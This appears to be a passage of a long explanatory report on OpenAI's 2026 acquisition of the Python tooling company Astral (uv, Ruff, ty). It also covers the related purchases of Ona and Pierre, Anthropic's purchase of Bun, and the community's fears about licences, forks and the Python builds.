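Marsh started Astral in late 2022, after his side project Ruff attracted more interest than he had expected. Astral launched publicly in April 2023 with $4 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Accel, Swagath reports. Accel also led the next funding round, and Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, led the one after that. Willison could find no earlier announcement of either of these later rounds, so the total Astral raised isn't public.

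Venture capital firms expect a young company to become much more valuable, then get their money back when it is sold or listed on the stock market. By the time of the sale, programmers were downloading Astral's tools hundreds of millions of times a month without paying anything. In the thread *OpenAI to acquire Astral* on Python's discussion forum, one developer recalled wondering several times how the company planned to make money from the great team it was assembling.

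Astral planned to keep its tools free under permissive licences and sell online services to companies that used them. In August 2025, it announced the first of these services, a package registry called pyx. Like PyPI, pyx supplied libraries to programs such as uv, but it also let companies store their own private packages.

pyx was meant to solve problems that uv couldn't solve from a programmer's own computer. For example, if no ready-made build of a library suits a team's machines, each member may have to build it separately. A registry can store one build for the whole team. This is particularly useful for PyTorch, a popular library for training AI models, because its builds have to match the software that controls the graphics chips. Marsh expected companies to pay for help with this, since machine-learning researchers are expensive and lose time to failed installations.

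The first customers for pyx included Ramp, a financial software company, Intercom, which makes customer-service software, and fal, which runs AI models for other companies. About a quarter of Astral's staff, including Marsh, worked on pyx, and the rest worked on the free tools. Marsh said that pyx had "real revenue" and a small number of very good customers, many of whom had come to Astral through the free tools. He gave no figures, but said revenue had grown well, though much more slowly than at start-ups that reach $100 million within months.

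There is no sign that Astral was failing or had to sell. But its business was only about seven months old, and making it work would have taken more and more of the company's attention. Willison wondered how much the investors influenced the decision, since they could presumably exchange their Astral shares for OpenAI shares, but neither company has said.

pyx itself was probably not what OpenAI wanted. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires open-source Python tooling startup Astral* (2026) suggested that it could bring in new revenue, but neither company's announcement mentioned it, and Willison doubted that it made sense inside OpenAI. By June, Marsh's team was preparing to close the hosted service and had begun moving its developers to other work.

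### Engineers or tools?

Outside observers disagreed about what OpenAI wanted from Astral. Keegan's *OpenAI acquires Astral, adding talent to Codex team* emphasised the programmers. Willison thought OpenAI wanted both the people and the products, and found its message about this slightly confusing.

One possible reason for the purchase is the Astral engineers' skill in Rust, the language Codex's command-line program is written in. Willison counts them among the best Rust programmers in the industry, and suggests that one of them, known as BurntSushi, might alone be worth the price of the company. BurntSushi wrote ripgrep (`rg`), the search program that OpenAI's Codex models tend to use, so Codex relied on this engineer's work well before the purchase.

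Astral's licences also support this reading. They let anyone copy, change and redistribute uv, Ruff and ty, so OpenAI could have built the tools into Codex for free or published its own versions. But it would then have had to find engineers to maintain them, and the people who knew the code best worked at Astral, where they had other customers.

But OpenAI kept the Astral team together as a group within Codex, which Marsh still leads. In its first weeks there, the team agreed on a mission and set two-month goals, most of which concerned its existing tools. OpenAI would hardly have needed this arrangement if it had only wanted Rust programmers for the Codex app.

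It is hard to tell whether OpenAI mainly wanted Astral's tools or its team, because it bought both, and open-source tools that change every week depend on the people who keep working on them. Willison warned from experience that a purchase of both a product and a team can later turn into a purchase of the team alone.

### A response to Anthropic?

Swagath described the deal as a response to growing competition from Anthropic, whose Claude Code is the main rival to Codex. Willison said that both companies had spent most of 2025 making their models better at coding, and that $200-a-month subscriptions were bringing in billions of dollars a year.

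Anthropic had already made a similar purchase. On 2 December 2025 it bought Bun, a start-up that makes tools for the programming language JavaScript. The purchase, for an undisclosed price, was Anthropic's first acquisition, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes first acquisition with purchase of Bun to accelerate Claude Code* (2025). Bun is a runtime, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. It also includes a package manager, which does for JavaScript what uv does for Python, and a program for running tests.

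In both deals, an AI company bought a small team known for fast, free tools and promised to keep those tools open source. But Bun was much more closely connected to its buyer's product. Claude Code had adopted Bun in July 2025, as Willison (2025) recalled in *Anthropic acquires Bun*. It is distributed as a Bun executable, a single file that contains both the runtime and the program, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code’s $1B ARR*, so a fault in Bun could stop Claude Code from working.

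Anthropic had also worked closely with Bun for months, including on a new installer for Claude Code. By then, Claude Code was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its public release. It would have been risky to leave such an important part of the product to a start-up that might run out of money or change direction.

Codex does not depend on Astral in this way. A programmer can use it without installing uv, Ruff or ty, and it runs those tools only when a Python project calls for them. OpenAI depended on Astral mostly in its own engineering work. The Bun purchase protected a product that Anthropic sold, whereas the Astral purchase strengthened tools that OpenAI's programmers and many of its customers used.

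Willison also described a worse possibility, that OpenAI would use its ownership of uv as leverage against Anthropic. For example, OpenAI might give Codex new features first or design them to work badly in Claude Code. The licences limit this risk because Anthropic could continue developing its own copy of the tools. So far, new features such as `uv check` also work in Claude Code.

Competition helps explain why OpenAI was spending money on companies that serve programmers. It explains the choice of Astral less well, since OpenAI was buying several other companies around the same time. Willison noted that in the three months before the deal, OpenAI had also acquired Promptfoo and the scientific writing platform Crixet, and had hired the creator of the open-source project OpenClaw.

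### Ona and Pierre

OpenAI bought two more companies for Codex later in the year, each covering a different part of software work:

| Company | Announced | Joined OpenAI | Part of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral | 19 March 2026 | about early May | Installing Python libraries and checking Python code |
| Ona | 11 June 2026 | 10 August 2026 | Giving agents a secure place to run for hours or days |
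| Pierre | 4 November 2026 | no date given at the announcement | Storing code, tracking its history and reviewing changes |

Ona began in Germany as Gitpod, which let programmers work on a computer in the cloud instead of their own laptops. It renamed itself in late 2025 and rebuilt its product around AI agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Ona to run Codex agents inside the customer’s own cloud*. An agent on a laptop normally stops when the lid closes, but with Ona it can keep working in the cloud while its user follows its progress from a phone.

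Ona also lets the agent run inside a customer's own cloud systems, while OpenAI supplies the model and coordinates the work. The customer decides which data and passwords the agent can use and keeps a record of what it does. This matters to banks and drug companies, which can't easily send their code and data elsewhere. Ona's chief executive, Landgraf, wrote in *Ona is joining OpenAI* that customers were running 13 times as many agent sessions a week as at the start of the year. He had not been thinking of selling three months earlier, around the time of the Astral announcement, but conversations with Altman, Sottiaux and the Codex team changed his mind.

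Pierre works on what happens to code after an agent writes it. Most programmers use Git, a program that records every version of a project and lets several people work on separate copies, called branches, before combining them. Agents strain Git more because many can work on the same project at once. OpenAI had this problem and built its own system, Pando, to handle Git for its engineers and their agents. It described Pando publicly two days before announcing its purchase of Pierre.

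Pierre's main product, Code Storage, lets other apps store code and its Git history online. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* that one customer, the AI company Lovable, used it to cut the delay in retrieving code by about 70%. Some observers saw the deal as a challenge to Microsoft's GitHub. OpenAI (2026) plans to bring Code Storage's features into Codex and will let existing customers keep using the service in the meantime. As with Astral, the deal needed regulatory approval, and the companies did not disclose the price.

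Pierre is a closer match for Bun than Astral is, because the Codex app already used two of Pierre's open-source libraries when OpenAI announced the purchase. Trees displays a project's files and folders, and Diffs shows which lines of code have changed.

Together, the three companies' products handle much of the work that accompanies a change to a program. If an agent had to fix the free-shipping bug in the online shop, Ona could supply the computer it worked on, and Astral's tools could install the missing library and check the code. Pierre's software could then store the new version and show the programmer what had changed. The model would still have to find the bug, and someone would have to approve the fix.

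This sequence fits the goal OpenAI set out in March, although it doesn't prove that OpenAI had planned all three purchases by then. Astral's contribution is the narrowest of the three because its main tools are for Python, while Ona and Pierre can handle projects in any programming language.

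## What did Python developers fear, and what has happened since?

Many Python developers feared that OpenAI would let Astral's tools decline, use them against rivals, change their licence, or control the ready-built copies of Python that other tools rely on. By December 2026, seven months after the team joined OpenAI, the tools were still free and Astral was still releasing new versions often. The quick decline that some feared has not happened, but it is too early to judge predictions about what OpenAI will do in a few years. Python's own replacement for Astral's builds doesn't seem to have arrived.

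### Would OpenAI neglect the tools?

The Hacker News thread *Astral to Join OpenAI* included both congratulations and pessimism. bobajeff worried that work on Codex would distract the team, and natemcintosh expected a few good years and then a decline in investment. In the thread *OpenAI to acquire Astral* on Python's discussion forum, one participant recalled that Microsoft had paid for a project to speed up CPython and then shut it down. The participant thought company support would inevitably end and saw no reason to be angry when it did.

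Douglas Creager, who works at Astral, answered that the team would maintain the tools with the same care as before. But in a comment that Willison quotes, he admitted that nobody could guarantee what might change years later. Marsh told Talk Python that the reactions reminded him of those he got when he first formed a company, and that only actions over time would persuade the sceptics. His team listed what it wanted to be able to say about the tools a year later, first of all that they were still open source.

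Marsh also said that the rate of releases had stayed about the same before, during and after the purchase. Public release dates support this. In August 2025, Astral released two more versions of uv within 13 days of version 0.8.12, according to NewReleases' *pypi uv 0.8.12*. Version 0.11.0 came out in March 2026, and NewReleases' *pypi uv 0.11.12* (2026) dates its twelfth update to 8 May, about when the team joined OpenAI. Version 0.12.0 came out on 28 July, according to Astral's *Release 0.12.0* (2026). An automatic update notice on the code-hosting site GitLab, *chore(deps): update dependency uv to v0.12.3*, shows three more updates by 7 August.

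That is about one release a week in the 2025 sample, one every three to six days in the spring (depending on when in March the count starts) and one every three or four days in the summer. The samples are short, and the summer's pace may partly reflect quick fixes, which a version with large changes often needs. A one-line correction also counts the same as a major feature.

The larger releases are better evidence that development continued. In uv 0.12.0, Astral made the tool safer, more correct and closer to Python's standards, with changes that could break some existing projects. Westbrook (2026) announced in *Ruff v0.16.0* that Ruff would now apply 413 rules by default, up from 59. Astral had not changed the default set since version 0.1.0, although the total number of rules had grown from 708 to 968. In December, Astral released the stable version of ty that Marsh had promised for later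 in the year.

Marsh's statements about staffing are harder to check, because outsiders can't see how the team's members divide their time. In June, he told Kennedy that about as many people were working on each tool as before, and that the team wanted to catch up on long-requested features, such as installing a program from a Git repository with the exact library versions its author had locked. But the team had been at OpenAI for only a month by then.

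Release dates also don't show how long a bug report waits for an answer. Marsh said coding agents had made this work harder. Anyone can now produce a plausible change to uv with almost no effort, but a maintainer may still need an hour to read and understand it. The team also receives bug reports that are clearly unedited language model output. When a maintainer asks a follow-up question, the sender pastes it into an agent and pastes back the answer. Outside contributors could therefore wait longer even if OpenAI gave the team all the time it needed.

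### What OpenAI closed and what it gave away

In June, after the purchase, Marsh said the team would wind down the hosted version of pyx, Astral's paid package registry for companies. Customers who stored private packages there would need another supplier.

Astral now offers its work on packages for graphics chips for free. It publishes ready-built packages that go with PyTorch, with installation instructions. Each package must match the user's versions of PyTorch and CUDA, the software that runs calculations on Nvidia's chips. For FlashAttention, a package that speeds up language models, Astral offers seven builds of the latest listed version for CUDA 12.6 alone, one for each version of PyTorch from 2.6 to 2.12.

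The collection has 22 packages for CUDA 12.8, nine for CUDA 13.2 and only one for the older CUDA 11.8. Still, programmers got it because of the purchase. Marsh said that Astral had wanted to release the work earlier, but as an independent company it first had to think about how to build a business around it.

Some critics objected to that business model more than to OpenAI. On Hacker News, a developer called dahlia argued that start-ups build free tools quickly and leave the community with the costs when the founders sell. The developer, who maintains a project with money from the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public fund for open-source software, recommended public or non-profit funding instead. Such funding takes longer to get and provides less money, but it doesn't come from investors who expect a sale.

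OpenAI has given some money to open source since the deal. In June, it joined the Rust Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language Astral's tools use, and promised $600,000 in total, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 成为 Rust 基金会白金会员，合计赞助 60 万美元* (2026). Astral had earlier started a sponsorship fund of $26,000 a year, with $16,000 for projects and their maintainers and $10,000 for language foundations. For comparison, Miricioiu's *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (2026) announced that the software company Sentry gave $1 million to maintainers and foundations this year. OpenAI's contribution is much larger than Astral's, but money for Rust does not pay the people who work on pip or the other alternatives to uv.

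### Would OpenAI favour Codex?

Other developers had their own versions of Willison's fear that OpenAI might use uv as leverage against Anthropic. On Hacker News, petercooper suggested that an owner could gradually change a tool, or steer its development, so that it worked less well for competitors. Another user, japhyr, imagined a commercial uv full of OpenAI's additions next to a plainer community version. Fiveplus predicted that promises of openness last about 18 months before a company starts to collect invasive data about users. Moezd suggested that things could go wrong even if OpenAI did nothing, because companies that use Claude Code might tell their agents to avoid a rival's tool.

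No feature of uv, Ruff or ty is known to work only in Codex. Sklenka wrote in October that each tool should remain useful by itself and work with the rest of the Python ecosystem. The free GPU packages are consistent with this, because Astral gives instructions for pip as well as uv.

OpenAI influences what the team works on first. Marsh said that trying ty on OpenAI's code helped the team decide which problems were urgent and which could wait. The team may therefore get to a company's problems later if its code looks very different from OpenAI's.

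One recent change makes new projects depend a little more on Astral, though not on Codex. Willison (2026), in *uv 0.12.0*, compared the files that uv creates for a new project before and after the July release. The new files make Astral's own uv_build the build backend, the program that turns source code into an installable package. Programmers can name a different backend in the same settings, but many people never change a default.

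Fiveplus's 18 months would end in September 2027. According to the record so far, OpenAI did not use the tools against its rivals right away, when many people were watching for it.

### Could OpenAI change the licence?

uv comes under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive, as *OpenAI bought Astral, will I keep using uv?* points out. OpenAI can't take back the versions that people already have. It could, however, publish later versions on stricter terms.

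On the forum Lobsters, a commenter on Willison's article thought even this would be difficult. Some companies make outside contributors sign over the copyright in their code, so that the company can change the licence later. The commenter had skimmed Astral's guide for contributors and found no such requirement. But the MIT licence lets anyone include the code in a product with different terms, as long as they keep the original copyright notice. OpenAI could add new code under another licence without asking the old contributors, so the missing requirement protects users less than the commenter hoped.

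Astral has announced no change of licence since the deal, and Marsh called it "incredibly obvious" that the tools would still be open source a year later. Companies often restrict a licence when they need to earn money from a project or stop others from selling it. The purchase removed the first motive for now, because Marsh's team no longer depends on income from its tools. OpenAI's finances could bring that motive back, and one Hacker News user asked what would happen when the company's cash ran out.

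### Could the community fork uv?

The most common reply to these fears was that anyone could fork the tools. Armin Ronacher created Rye, a Python project manager that Astral took over and effectively merged with uv. He had made this argument in 2024, after reading uv's code and finding it a "very forkable and maintainable thing". Even if Astral shut down or did something dishonest with the licence, he wrote, Python programmers would be better off than before uv existed. After the announcement, Creager wrote that because the licences are permissive, the worst case is "fork and move on", not that the software disappears.

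Sceptics on Python's forum accepted the legal point but doubted that enough people could do the work. A maintainer would have to care about Python packaging, know Rust well, not already work for Astral, and have hours to spare every week. One participant tried to count the candidates. GitHub listed 536 contributors to uv in March, but many had contributed only once or had not written any Rust. The participant therefore counted only accounts with at least five commits (saved changes to the code):

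| Group | Accounts |
|---|---|
| All contributors | 536 |
| At least five commits | 57 |
| Of these, automated accounts, including one for Claude | 3 |
| Of these, publicly listed members of Astral | 9 |
| Remaining possible maintainers | 45 |

The participant considered 45 a generous upper limit. Five small documentation changes would be enough for someone to be counted, and few of these people would want to run the whole project. But the count leaves out skilled Rust programmers who had never worked on uv because Astral was already doing it well. A successful fork could attract some of them, especially if a company paid for the work.

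The optimists pointed to OpenTofu, a fork of the infrastructure program Terraform, and to pygame-ce, a fork of a Python game library. Another participant asked one of them whether they would fork uv and maintain it. The optimist had already made a copy but still had to work out how to build it. On Hacker News, selectnull had noticed that many commenters said somebody should fork uv, but none said "I will fork it".

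Participants in the Python forum thread also disagreed about how much Rust a maintainer would need to know, since it makes up 98.3% of uv's code. One thought fluency was essential. Another replied that Rust's compiler catches so many mistakes that experienced programmers from other languages could keep uv usable while they learned. The second view is plausible for small repairs, but less so for the part of uv that chooses compatible versions of libraries.

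A fork would also need someone to rebuild and pay for Astral's infrastructure. On Hacker News, hatefulheart pointed out that Astral runs a large automated system that, among other things, packages Python itself for uv to install.

One participant on the Python forum argued that if forking were a real alternative, OpenAI would have forked the tools instead of buying the company. But OpenAI also wanted engineers to develop the tools further, whereas a community fork might only have to keep uv working.

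How urgent even that would be depends on whether people need new versions of Python. *OpenAI bought Astral, will I keep using uv?* estimates that people could use uv for about five years with almost no changes. But a frozen copy would not offer new Python versions, because uv adds them through updates such as 0.11.12, which added the first beta of Python 3.15. A small group could probably make these updates and fix security flaws, but not add features as fast as Astral does.

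Coding agents could make a fork harder or easier. A commenter on Lobsters feared that if Astral used agents heavily, anyone who forked its tools would inherit a huge amount of code that no person had written. The concern is plausible, since Marsh has said that he had hardly typed any code himself for months. But outsiders can also use agents to understand and change unfamiliar code.

The number of forks on GitHub is no guide to any of this, because GitHub calls any personal copy a fork, and programmers routinely make one just to propose a change. uv already had 2,800 forks before the announcement. One of its forks, owned by a user called epage, still has Astral's own description and installation instructions.

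By December, no organised fork seemed to have become a real alternative to uv, and no prominent project seemed to have left uv because of the deal. This doesn't prove that a fork would fail. One participant in the same forum thread argued that there was no point in starting one while Astral's paid staff were putting in far more time than volunteers could. The danger would come later, if OpenAI moved the whole team to other work and fewer of the people who know the code might be free to help.

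### Who controls the builds of Python?

The licence is less reassuring for python-build-standalone, which supplies uv with ready-built copies of Python. Gregory Szorc created the project and later asked Marsh for help. Astral's employees began to contribute, and the company took it over in December 2024. Willison, in *Transferring Python Build Standalone Stewardship to Astral*, reported that people had downloaded the builds more than 70 million times, 50 million of them since uv's release earlier that year. Other tools, including Hatch, Poetry and pipx, can install these builds, so programmers who avoid uv may still rely on Astral for Python itself.

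People can read a program's source code, but their computers run a file that somebody compiled from it. "I do not want OpenAI putting their fingers in my Python binaries," heavyset_go wrote on Hacker News. A participant on the Python forum thought it was a real problem for any single company to own such an important distribution, and that OpenAI's public image made it worse. For uv, Astral publishes signed records that let users check where a downloaded file came from, and NewReleases' *pypi uv 0.12.9* gives the command. These records can show that Astral's public project produced the file, but not that the code is harmless.

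Brett Cannon began work on an official alternative in October 2025, before the sale. *The Python Community's Institutional Response to the Astral Acquisition Has Begun* describes him as a long-time core developer of CPython. He wants Python's own website to offer builds that run from any folder. He wrote in the *OpenAI to acquire Astral* thread that the work was on hold. He had reviewed Astral's changes to CPython's build process at the end of January and was waiting for Astral to submit them to CPython. He was also about to publish a PEP, a formal proposal to the Python community, and planned to return to the builds after that.

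When Astral took over the project, it had promised to pass these changes on. Cannon said Astral had always supported the idea but had been too busy lately. The wait overlapped with the sale, which Marsh said had taken a lot of work and time. In June, Marsh said he still wanted CPython to adopt the changes, since Astral would then have fewer to maintain, but that both sides had to find the time. One person was working on python-build-standalone full time, as before the sale.

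The python-build-standalone project has remained active. NewReleases' *github astral-sh/python-build-standalone 20260504* (2026) lists a release with a new test version of CPython in early May, and the project's *Technical Notes* (2026) describe a version from 1 September. The notes also explain what maintainers must do when a major new version of Python comes out, which would help anyone who had to take over.

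The official builds do not seem to have arrived. When Python 3.15 came out in October, the download menu on the Python Software Foundation's *Python Release Python 3.15.0* listed Windows, macOS, Android and iOS, but not Linux. This is weak evidence, since test builds could exist elsewhere. Still, this fear is the least resolved by the available evidence. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI has not misused the existing builds, but there is still no official replacement for the tools to use.

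### Could programmers do without uv?

Damian Shaw, who helps to maintain pip, thought the community should worry less about losing uv and put more work into other tools. In a post in the *OpenAI to acquire Astral* thread, he went through what uv offers and how close the alternatives were in March:

| What uv offers | The alternatives in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fast installation from a shared cache | pip could adopt the same method |
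| Fast handling of version numbers | Faster since version 26.0 of packaging, a library that pip and other tools use, with a further large gain planned before 26.2 |
| An advanced way to choose compatible versions | Shaw was working on one for pip |
| Lock files | pip could create standard ones, but not yet install from them |
| Making installed libraries match the project's list | pip-tools could do it, and Shaw wanted to add it to pip |
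| Managing whole projects | Poetry, Hatch and PDM |
| One program for everything | Some project managers already came close |

Shaw expected the planned change to version numbers to speed up the most complicated cases more than tenfold. He argued that other tools could offer most of uv's conveniences fairly soon, but he used uv a lot himself and was not asking anyone to stop.

Another participant pointed out that his list had missed uv's ability to run on a computer without Python. pip is a Python program. Its developers could bundle it with a private copy of Python, but that would be a large change and would probably need paid staff. They also can't just rewrite the slow parts in Rust, because the copy of pip that comes with Python has to be the same file on every platform, and compiled Rust code is specific to one. Hatch, Poetry and PDM don't have this restriction.

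Competition from uv had already improved the older tools. pip gained a way to ignore packages published after a given date, and Hatch gained support for workspaces, which let programmers develop several related packages together. One participant credited uv with showing how much a paid team could achieve and hoped this would persuade others to fund packaging work, whatever happened to uv.

Common standards may offer an easier way out than a fork. If a project describes its libraries in a format that every tool understands, its developers can switch without rewriting much. One participant in the forum thread used uv all the time but had almost no uv-specific settings in his projects. Cannon was working on more of these standards so that using uv would feel like "a choice and not a requirement".

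Some of uv's features still have no standard equivalent. For example, a programmer can set a script to use a library directly from a folder on their computer, so that changes to the library take effect at once, but this setting only works in uv. Hatch's developer planned to add a similar feature during 2026, but a shared format would be harder to agree on because the tools handle such cases differently.
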